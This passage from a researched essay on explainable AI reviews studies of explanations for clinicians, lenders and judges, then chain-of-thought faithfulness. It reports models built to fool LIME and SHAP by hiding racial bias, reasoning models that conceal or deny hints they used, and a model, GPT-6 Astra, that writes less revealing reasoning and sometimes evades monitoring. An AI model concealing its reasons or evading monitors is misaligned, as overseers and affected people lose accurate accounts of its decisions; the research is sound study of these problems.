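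Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed a related problem in earlier research. They compared eight studies in which explanations had made people more accurate, and in every one the AI would have done better alone. One study tested predictions of dangerously low blood oxygen, scored on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. People alone scored 0.66, people with the AI and its explanations scored 0.78, and the AI alone scored 0.81. The explanations may have helped only by persuading people to defer to the more accurate AI. If so, a hospital could get the same benefit by using the AI alone.

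Bansal and colleagues therefore set up tasks in which the AI was about as accurate as the people. They recruited 1,626 online workers, not all of whom passed the screening, and assigned about 100 to each condition. The workers judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered reasoning questions from the law school admission test. Some had no help, some saw the AI's answer and confidence level, and the rest also saw an explanation. The explanations highlighted influential words in the reviews and gave a short argument, written by a person, for the law school questions. Workers could earn a bonus, but not by simply following the AI.

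On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People shown the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%, and people also shown explanations reached 88%. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either. For beer reviews and law school questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

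On the book reviews, however, when the AI was wrong, people given an explanation did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on the books were easy to spot, so the workers learned to be wary of it. Explanations may do less harm when users know enough to catch the AI's errors. Online workers judging beer reviews have no special knowledge or professional responsibility, so it might be reasonable to expect better from clinicians.

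### Clinicians and a biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested clinicians with a model that made systematic errors. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and estimated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

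Each clinician first diagnosed two patients without AI, with a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. They then diagnosed six patients with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a biased one. The study randomly assigned some clinicians to also see image-based explanations. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations could show that the biased model was relying on something irrelevant, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

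| Model | Change in accuracy without explanations (95% interval) | Change in accuracy with explanations (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw explanations did 2.3 points better than those who didn't, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The true benefit could be as large as seven points, but even that would not have made up for the eleven points the clinicians lost by having the model.

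The result seriously challenges the idea that professionals can catch a machine's mistakes if they see the reasons for its output. The clinicians had relevant training, and the explanations pointed to the fault. Perhaps they didn't know how to read the highlighted images, or assumed that the model had detected something in the bones that they had missed. The result is less direct evidence about the FDA's rule, because software that analyses X-rays fails the rule's first condition and remains a device regardless of what it explains. The clinicians were also reading about patients instead of treating them, and might have examined the explanations more closely if they had expected to justify a diagnosis to a family or a colleague.

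Later studies of medical images have mostly found small benefits or none. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) reviews this research and rates only eight studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI's prediction, and finally with a map of the parts of the scan that influenced it. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the prediction, and 88.5% with the map. The second increase was not statistically significant, and because the conditions came in sequence, practice may have contributed to either increase.

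Another of the eight compared three kinds of explanation on 118 people and found that counterfactuals scored higher than the other two on understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the participants were not medical experts, and higher scores on those measures don't establish that anyone would make a better diagnosis.

An average can also hide differences between clinicians. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), clinicians estimated gestational age in three stages. The model's predictions reduced their errors, but adding explanations did not significantly change how much they relied on the model or said they trusted it. Clinicians who found the explanations helpful became more confident about some estimates and less confident about others, while the rest hardly changed. Those who found them helpful may have been using the explanations as intended, to decide which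 predictions to believe, but a change in confidence is useful only if it matches the model's accuracy.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 57 studies and identifies 11 in which clinicians' trust matched what the AI could do. In one of the 11, researchers varied whether the AI's recommendations were correct, and explanations made clinicians better overall at agreeing with the right ones and rejecting the wrong ones. But the review also cites that study as one of three in which clinicians' reliance sometimes came with problems such as automation bias, which explanations are supposed to prevent.

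### Advice from a language model

A physician shown an X-ray with a coloured patch has to work out what the patch means. A language model can give its reasons in sentences, which she can compare with what she knows about the disease. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested whether written explanations work better. They gave 101 US radiologists the same 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan, and asked them to diagnose each one in their own words.

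One group had no help. The others received advice from GPT-4, a language model first released in 2023, in one of three forms: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues left the model's errors in the advice.

Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2). They were also 7.2 points more accurate than those who got a single diagnosis and 9.7 points more accurate than those who got the list. The list was slightly longer than the reasoning, so length alone does not explain the advantage.

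But the step-by-step advice was also more accurate. It was right in 80% of cases, compared with 75% for the single diagnosis and 65% for the first diagnosis on the list. Radiologists in the reasoning group might therefore have done better even without reading the reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. The advantage remained when they adjusted for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct, but it was no longer significant when they kept only the cases in which every form of advice was right or every form was wrong. In those cases, accuracy was 94.0% with the reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the single diagnosis. As they note, this second test also discards the cases in which the advice made the most difference.

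They conclude that explaining the model's reasoning helps physicians find and correct its errors. Their figures on wrong advice give little support to this conclusion. When the model's diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model in 30.4% of cases if they had seen its reasoning, and in 30.6% if they had seen only the single diagnosis. These percentages are based on the few cases in which the model was wrong, and it was not always wrong about the same cases.

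Radiologists who saw the list did much worse. When the model's first answer and its explanation were both wrong, they gave that answer in 80.0% of cases. This is surprising, because physicians draw up such lists themselves to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. In a pilot for the beer reviews, Bansal and colleagues also found that arguments for both answers made people rely a little less on wrong advice. A list that gives a reason for each of five diagnoses may look so thorough that radiologists feel no need to add a sixth.

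So far, there is stronger evidence that explanations influence clinicians than that they make clinicians more discerning. There is some positive evidence, though, from people without medical training, who interpreted radiology reports in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* (2025). In some tasks, both they and the AI were wrong at first, and the explanation for the AI's wrong answer led them to the right one. An explanation may have this effect when it draws attention to evidence that readers can interpret for themselves. It would then matter less whether the explanation describes how the AI reached its answer.

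### Validation or explanation

If explanations don't reliably help clinicians catch errors, hospitals could instead put effort into checking that a model works. Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued for this in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). They accepted that explanation methods can help developers and auditors find out how a model behaves in general, but objected to using them to justify or check a decision about one patient.

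A heatmap of a chest X-ray, for example, marks the regions that most influenced a diagnosis of pneumonia. A marked region may contain both signs of infection and details unrelated to pneumonia, such as the edge of the heart. The map doesn't show which of these the model used, so the physician has to guess, and she will naturally assume it was the signs she would have looked for herself. A map that looks correct can therefore reassure her without good reason. The explanation method can also fail independently of the model, so she has to consider errors in both.

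They instead recommended thorough validation, which means testing the model on patients who were not in its training data, including patients at other hospitals and from different groups. Like London, they compared AI with drugs that doctors use without fully understanding how the drugs work.

The trial by Jabbour and colleagues supports both of their points. Image-based explanations did not protect clinicians from the biased model's errors, and comparing the model's accuracy in older and younger patients could have exposed an age-related bias before any clinician used the model. Even with a heatmap, a physician who sees a few such patients a week would struggle to notice the pattern.

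On this view, the United States exemption looks odd. A developer can avoid FDA review of whether its software is safe and effective if the software lets clinicians review its reasons. The FDA partly makes up for this by treating validation as part of the explanation. It wants clinicians to see the results of clinical studies and judge whether they apply to their patients. But this leaves busy physicians to assess evidence that a regulator has experts to assess. Gonzalez and Newberger warn that programs offering risk scores or likely diagnoses may endanger patients if nobody has properly validated them.

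Validation has limits too, because a model that is accurate on average can still be wrong about a particular patient. The physician may know, for example, that the patient started taking steroids yesterday, and need to find out whether the program took that into account. To do so, she needs a list of the inputs and a note of what was missing. The FDA recommends providing both, and any program can do so, however opaque the model. This kind of explanation avoids most of the objection to heatmaps, because it reports facts about the case without interpreting what the model detected.

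*Designing AI tools to advance health equity* (2026) argues that explanations are critical in poorer countries, where a clinician often can't order another test or ask a specialist to confirm what an AI suggests. The need is real, but the paper's evidence is mainly that clinicians accept and trust AI more when they can understand the results. If explanations also make wrong advice more convincing, they will do the most harm where clinicians can't order a second test that would expose the mistake.

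*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026) takes a middle position. It warns that most explanation methods make a system seem more interpretable than it is, and recommends telling clinicians what the system is for, where it fails, how uncertain it is and what evidence supports it. It also notes that clinicians can go wrong by ignoring good advice. Bansal and colleagues' results suggest that a confidence score may be a good first thing to show clinicians, since people who saw one with the AI's answer did better than either they or the AI did alone.

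### What patients are owed

There are reasons besides accuracy to explain something to a patient. A surgeon who operates successfully on a patient without asking her has still wronged her. In *Lessons from Clinical Communications for Explainable AI*, Menon, Omar and colleagues (2024) argue that an explanation can have value in itself, because it treats the person who receives it as someone able to deliberate about her own life. This is the most important reply to Ghassemi and her co-authors, although the paper does not cite them. If Menon, Omar and colleagues are right, an experiment on diagnostic accuracy can't settle whether a patient should get an explanation.

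The model for these explanations is informed consent, in which a physician tells a patient about the benefits, risks and alternatives of a treatment, and the patient decides whether to have it. Physicians' professional role has long obliged them to tell patients the truth, but for most of history it did not oblige them to offer a choice. American courts began to insist on patients' autonomy in the early 20th century, and a 1957 decision added that patients must understand what they are told. Pressure from patients, including the feminist self-help movement, also changed what physicians thought they owed them. As with lenders, the physician's role is much older than the present duty to give reasons.

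Informed consent also shows that an incomplete explanation can still be good. The American Medical Association tells physicians to tailor what they disclose to what the patient wants to know and can take in. Menon and colleagues give the example of radiation for lung cancer, where a dose strong enough to treat the tumour may damage the heart or the oesophagus. Patients weigh these risks differently, particularly at different ages, so a patient needs to know about the trade-off but not how the software calculated the dose.

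This example weakens the case for explaining the model. Consent is mostly about the treatment and its risks. A physician could discuss these and respect the patient without a heatmap, using only validation results and her own reasons for agreeing with the program. Patients may want to know more when the advice is unwelcome or the physician disagrees with it. For example, they may ask about false positives when a mammogram shows a possible lump.

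Respect also depends on the explanation being honest. Menon and colleagues compare giving users a technical explanation that means nothing to them to a physician speaking only in jargon. They think bad explanations could damage trust in AI more than no explanation would. A patient who gets a clear but misleading reason for her treatment may feel respected, but she is making her decision based on false information.

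Every member of the team admits to having signed a long consent form at the dentist's without reading it. Hospitals often write such forms in legal language to protect themselves, and a form can meet the consent requirement without informing anyone. When consent does work, it is because of a professional norm. Physicians learn how to talk to patients from senior colleagues. They also correct one another, and can lose their reputation if they treat patients with disrespect. Software developers have no comparable training or system of professional discipline.

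AI explanations could become paperwork that nobody reads. Menon and colleagues mention a study in which researchers drafted policies on explanations alongside the AI models the policies would cover. The researchers found it easy to write poor explanations that met the letter of a policy but defeated its purpose. Menon and colleagues suggest that regulators ask for evidence that users understand the explanations, just as they already ask for evidence about drugs and devices. The FDA's guidance is weaker, saying only that developers may "in some cases" need to test whether clinicians can use the information they get.

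## Whether an explanation is true of the system that gives it

A loan applicant may understand her lender's explanation even though it is false. Suppose the lender's letter cites a late payment, but the model rejected her because she had been in her job for only eight months. She may believe the letter, pay every bill on time for a year, then move to a better job just before she reapplies, and be refused again for the same reason. The lender owed her the actual reason for its decision, so it failed in its duty even though the explanation satisfied her. An honest lender can fail in the same way if its explanation software gives it the wrong reason.

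Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody has a list of a model's true reasons to compare with an explanation. Researchers instead change the factors an explanation cites and see whether the output changes. If the lender removes the late payment from the application and the model then approves her, the late payment mattered. The lender should also change what the explanation leaves out. If a longer time in the job reverses the refusal, the letter omitted something important.

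A true explanation can fail this test. If a model refuses anyone who has either a late payment or less than a year in their job, removing the late payment won't change the decision for an applicant who has both. An altered application may also describe someone who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old who has held a credit card for 15 years. The model's output for that application may be a poor guide to its decisions on real ones.

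### Testing post-hoc explanations

At a minimum, an explanation should depend on the model it is supposed to explain. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this for heatmaps like those clinicians have seen beside X-rays. They replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back. A network with random weights can't recognise anything, so a map of what the network had learned should change drastically.

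The simplest method, which measures how much a small change in each pixel would affect the output, passed the test because its maps changed when layers were randomized. GradCAM also passed. But two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same maps however many layers were random. Their maps looked much like those of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without any training. Two other methods kept the visible shape of a bird but mixed up which pixels counted for the answer and which counted against it, so people who judged the maps by eye could easily have missed the change.

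Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with randomly shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of these labels but learned nothing useful about new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero. A hospital that used such a method could get a sensible-looking map from a model that had learned nothing about disease.

Later work narrowed the finding. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every tested method that leaves the network's gradients unmodified responds to random weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result also depends on the images and the task. If a picture contains a single object, a good map and an edge detector may both outline it. When the researchers put several objects in each picture and trained the network to classify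 only one, guided backpropagation passed the test. A method that fails the original test may therefore still be useful for some tasks, but a plausible map is not evidence that the method works.

An explanation can also depend on the model and still miss the main basis for its decisions. LIME and SHAP, the methods described earlier for credit models, run altered versions of a person's data through the model. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) noticed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that these altered versions are often easy to tell apart from real people's data. They built models that decided real cases entirely by race or gender, but switched to a harmless decoy feature whenever the data looked artificial.

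| Data | What decided the real cases | Test cases in which LIME no longer ranked it first | Test cases in which SHAP no longer ranked it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,172 defendants in Florida | Race | 100% | 84% |
| 1,994 US communities | Share of white residents | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 German loan applicants | Gender | 91% | 85% |

SHAP was harder to fool. When the models used two decoys instead of one, the rate fell to 67% for defendants and 71% for communities. The models built to fool SHAP also matched the openly biased ones on only 75% to 91% of real cases, so hiding the bias reduced it somewhat.

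These models were built to deceive, so the experiment doesn't show how often the methods miss bias in an honest lender's model. A regulator could have found the bias in the German model without an explanation, by comparing its results for men and women. Regulators should therefore check outcomes as well as explanations, particularly when the company under examination supplies the model. Researchers have proposed defences, including one in *SHLIME* (2025).

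Even an honest lender may get different reasons from different explanation methods. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One interviewee described a loan refusal in which one method counted a bankruptcy as a reason for the refusal and another counted it in the applicant's favour. The team then compared six methods on four datasets. For a model that classified news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of their top 11 words. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but two other methods had a correlation of only 0.001.

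Some of this disagreement doesn't mean that either method is wrong. Suppose a model calculates risk like this:

risk = 3 × (late payments) + 1 × (credit cards)

An applicant has one late payment and six credit cards, and the lender's model gives each late payment a weight of 3 and each card a weight of 1. A method that ranks features by their effect per unit will put late payments first, by 3 to 1. A method that multiplies each effect by the applicant's own figure will put credit cards first, by 6 to 3. Both are exactly right about the model, but they measure different things, and a lender that doesn't know which one its software measures can't write the applicant an honest letter.

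Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to people who worked or did research in the field, and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) later proposed training models so that explanation methods agree about them. This might make a model easier to explain, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

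### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explaining one model with another is flawed in principle. If the explanation matched the original model perfectly, nobody would need the original. The explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and a person who receives it usually can't tell whether hers is one of them.

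An explanation can predict a model's outputs well and still give false reasons for them. Rudin's example is a model that predicts whether someone leaving prison will be arrested again. Such models usually rely on age and criminal history and don't include race. But both are correlated with race in the data, so a second model fitted to the outputs might produce the explanation "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black." That explanation might match most of the predictions, but it would be false because the first model doesn't use race. Slack and colleagues showed that an explanation can conceal a model's use of race, and Rudin argues that an explanation can also wrongly report it. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake in 2016, when it fitted a model that included race to the scores from COMPAS, the program used in Eric Loomis's sentencing. Even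 if COMPAS doesn't use race, it could still have a disparate impact on Black defendants.

Rudin recommends replacing COMPAS with a model that people can read. An algorithm called CORELS produced this one from Florida data:

```
IF       age 18-20 and male                  predict arrest within 2 years
ELSE IF  age 21-23 and 2-3 prior offences    predict arrest
ELSE IF  more than 3 prior offences          predict arrest
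ELSE                                         predict no arrest
```

CORELS searches for the list of rules that minimises

share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. On the Florida data, these three rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. A long form also gives clerks more chances to make mistakes. If they mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of the forms will contain an error.

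The main advantage for a judge is that she can see what the model leaves out. COMPAS doesn't factor in how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who read the three rules would notice the omission and could allow for it.

The usual objection is that simple models are less accurate. Krishna and colleagues note that complex models such as neural networks often do better, and the lender's decision trees described earlier beat a traditional scorecard. Rudin answers that the differences are usually small when the data consists of meaningful facts in a table. When she helped to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%, and the team gained much more by reading the results and correcting the data. She says she has never found a high-stakes problem that required a black box. This is one researcher's experience,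 though it covers medicine, criminal justice, energy and finance. She also accepts that interpretability is much harder to define for images.

People may also use a readable model badly. Krishna and colleagues cite a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which supposedly interpretable models could make people worse at noticing and correcting mistakes. People can also miss bias in a fully transparent model that uses a proxy for race. Neither problem is a reason to prefer black boxes, since post-hoc explanations have the same problems and may also be false.

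An explanation can be faithful to the model and still give a bad reason for a decision. Under the first rule, a 19-year-old man would learn that the model predicted his arrest because he was 19 and male. That explanation would be true, but a judge might well refuse to hold his age and sex against him. The man could at least object to the rule itself, which Loomis could not do.

Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would require companies to report how accurate an interpretable model would be. This would make sense for credit scores, where lenders already have the data to make the comparison. It would not help with large language models, which have no interpretable alternative.

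### Models that write out their reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to offer another solution. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. Each word the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so the text can affect the answer, whereas a heatmap drawn afterwards can't. But the model may not mention other things in the input that can also affect the answer.

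Researchers test for such omissions with hints:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask it again with a hint that favours a different answer.
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of answer switches in which the model acknowledges the hint. If a model switches its answer on 40 questions and acknowledges the hint on 10 of them, its rate is 25%.

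Turpin and colleagues used an early form of this test in 2023. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that they found suggested answers and patterns in the order of the answers systematically influenced models, but the models did not mention these influences in their reasoning. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When further training taught models to exploit the hints, they acknowledged doing so in less than 2% of cases. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) adds that some reasoning models explicitly denied seeing a hint they had used.

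Young's own experiment covered 12 models whose weights are public, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and had little to do with their size. It also depended on the hint:

| Hint | Switches in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
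|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The answer appears in data attached to the question | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| The answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

The two hints with the lowest rates resemble ordinary influences in a hospital or a bank. Suppose a patient's notes record that another physician suspected pneumonia. If a model adopts this opinion but cites only the X-ray, the next physician will mistake one opinion for two independent ones.

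These rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice Anthropic's figure, and suggests that his more explicit hints, a newer version of the model and a looser standard for acknowledgement may explain the difference. He also reclassified his results with a second system, which first searched for telltale phrases and then used other language models to judge the unclear cases. The rate for the professor hint rose from 53.9% to 97.3%. The phrase search counted any mention of the professor, even if the model then attributed its answer to something else, whereas the main method counted only reasoning that depended on him.

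People who read only the final answer learn much less. In a rough keyword count, references to the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but in only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young takes this to mean that the models suppress the acknowledgement, though answers are also shorter and have less room for it. Either way, a loan officer who copied the model's answer into a refusal letter could leave out a reason that appeared only in the model's reasoning.

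*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even without artificially planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to opposite questions, such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", and supports it with different arguments each time. Models trained to reason at length still did this, but less often.

### Whether an omission makes the reasoning false

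Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test mistakes incomplete explanations for false ones. A model's calculations are spread across a huge network, so any readable account must leave things out. In their first experiments, on three fairly small models, at least 80% of the reasoning was unfaithful by the hint test. In one of their other tests on those same cases, they replaced the entire reasoning with three dots and asked for the answer again. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one, so some reasoning that didn't mention the hint still affected the answer.

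Zaman and Srivastava also gave the models 16 attempts at questions with the professor hint. One model had about a 90% chance of acknowledging the hint at least once, while the other two stayed below 50%. For hints hidden in data or formatting, more attempts made little difference. They conclude that many omissions are a matter of selection and not true unfaithfulness. But repetition can make a rare admission look common, which matters because the applicant gets only one letter. A model that acknowledges a hint in one attempt out of ten has an 81% chance of doing so at least once in 16 attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁶).

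They are right that an incomplete account can still be useful, and that one test can't settle whether reasoning is faithful. But this is a weak defence for someone who is obliged to give reasons. In the hint test, the model gave a different answer without the hint, so the hint was one of the main reasons for its choice. A lender must disclose its principal reasons, and it can't justify omitting one by saying that the others were true.

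In 2023, Lanham and colleagues altered or shortened a model's reasoning and took an unchanged answer as a sign that the reasoning was an after-the-fact justification. They found that faithfulness by this measure rose with model size up to a point and then fell. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) questions this interpretation, because a capable model may get an easy question right with or without written reasoning. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) repeats a broader objection from Parcalabescu and Frank, that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent, not how the model works inside.

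Trusting a model's written reasoning may resemble the mistake McDermott criticised in the 1970s, when programmers credited a program with whatever their labels meant to a human reader. The three-dots test can check this because it removes the meaningful words, as McDermott's renaming did. If the answer stays the same, the words may have had no effect on it. If the answer changes, the comparison partly fails, because renaming a variable never changed what a program did. Even then, the words may not affect the model in the way a reader would expect from their meaning. Zaman and Srivastava found that a hint could influence the answer partly through reasoning that never mentioned it. Similarly, a model could write an argument about an X-ray to fit an earlier physician's opinion, and that argument could still affect the diagnosis.

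The comparison also applies to researchers who label parts of a network with concepts, as one of DARPA's teams did with wheels and handlebars. The label "wheel" is only the researcher's description of a part until she changes that part and finds that the network's response to wheels changes as expected.

### Less revealing reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

AI companies also read a model's reasoning to catch misbehaviour, which requires the reasoning to be monitorable. The system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, treats monitorability as the extent to which the reasoning contains incriminating information about what the model did wrong. This is a narrower requirement than faithfulness, because the reasoning could reveal every attempt to cheat and still omit why the model chose one diagnosis over another.

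OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when Astra launched on September 3, reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. The system card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI stresses that its concerns are based largely on such tests, but the system card says standard evaluations also show a decrease.

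OpenAI also reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the model's awareness of being tested limits what such results show. If the flags depended partly on what Astra wrote in its reasoning, some of the improvement could also come from less revealing text rather than better behaviour.

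OpenAI says it wants to keep its models' reasoning readable but also needs ways to audit them without relying on that reasoning. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worry about Astra's design, which uses looped Transformers. These repeat some internal processing before producing any text, so a model can do more of its work without leaving text to read. The experts were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the method further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. The companies would first have to agree on how to measure monitorability, and Young's two ways of classifying the same reasoning gave overall rates 13 points apart.
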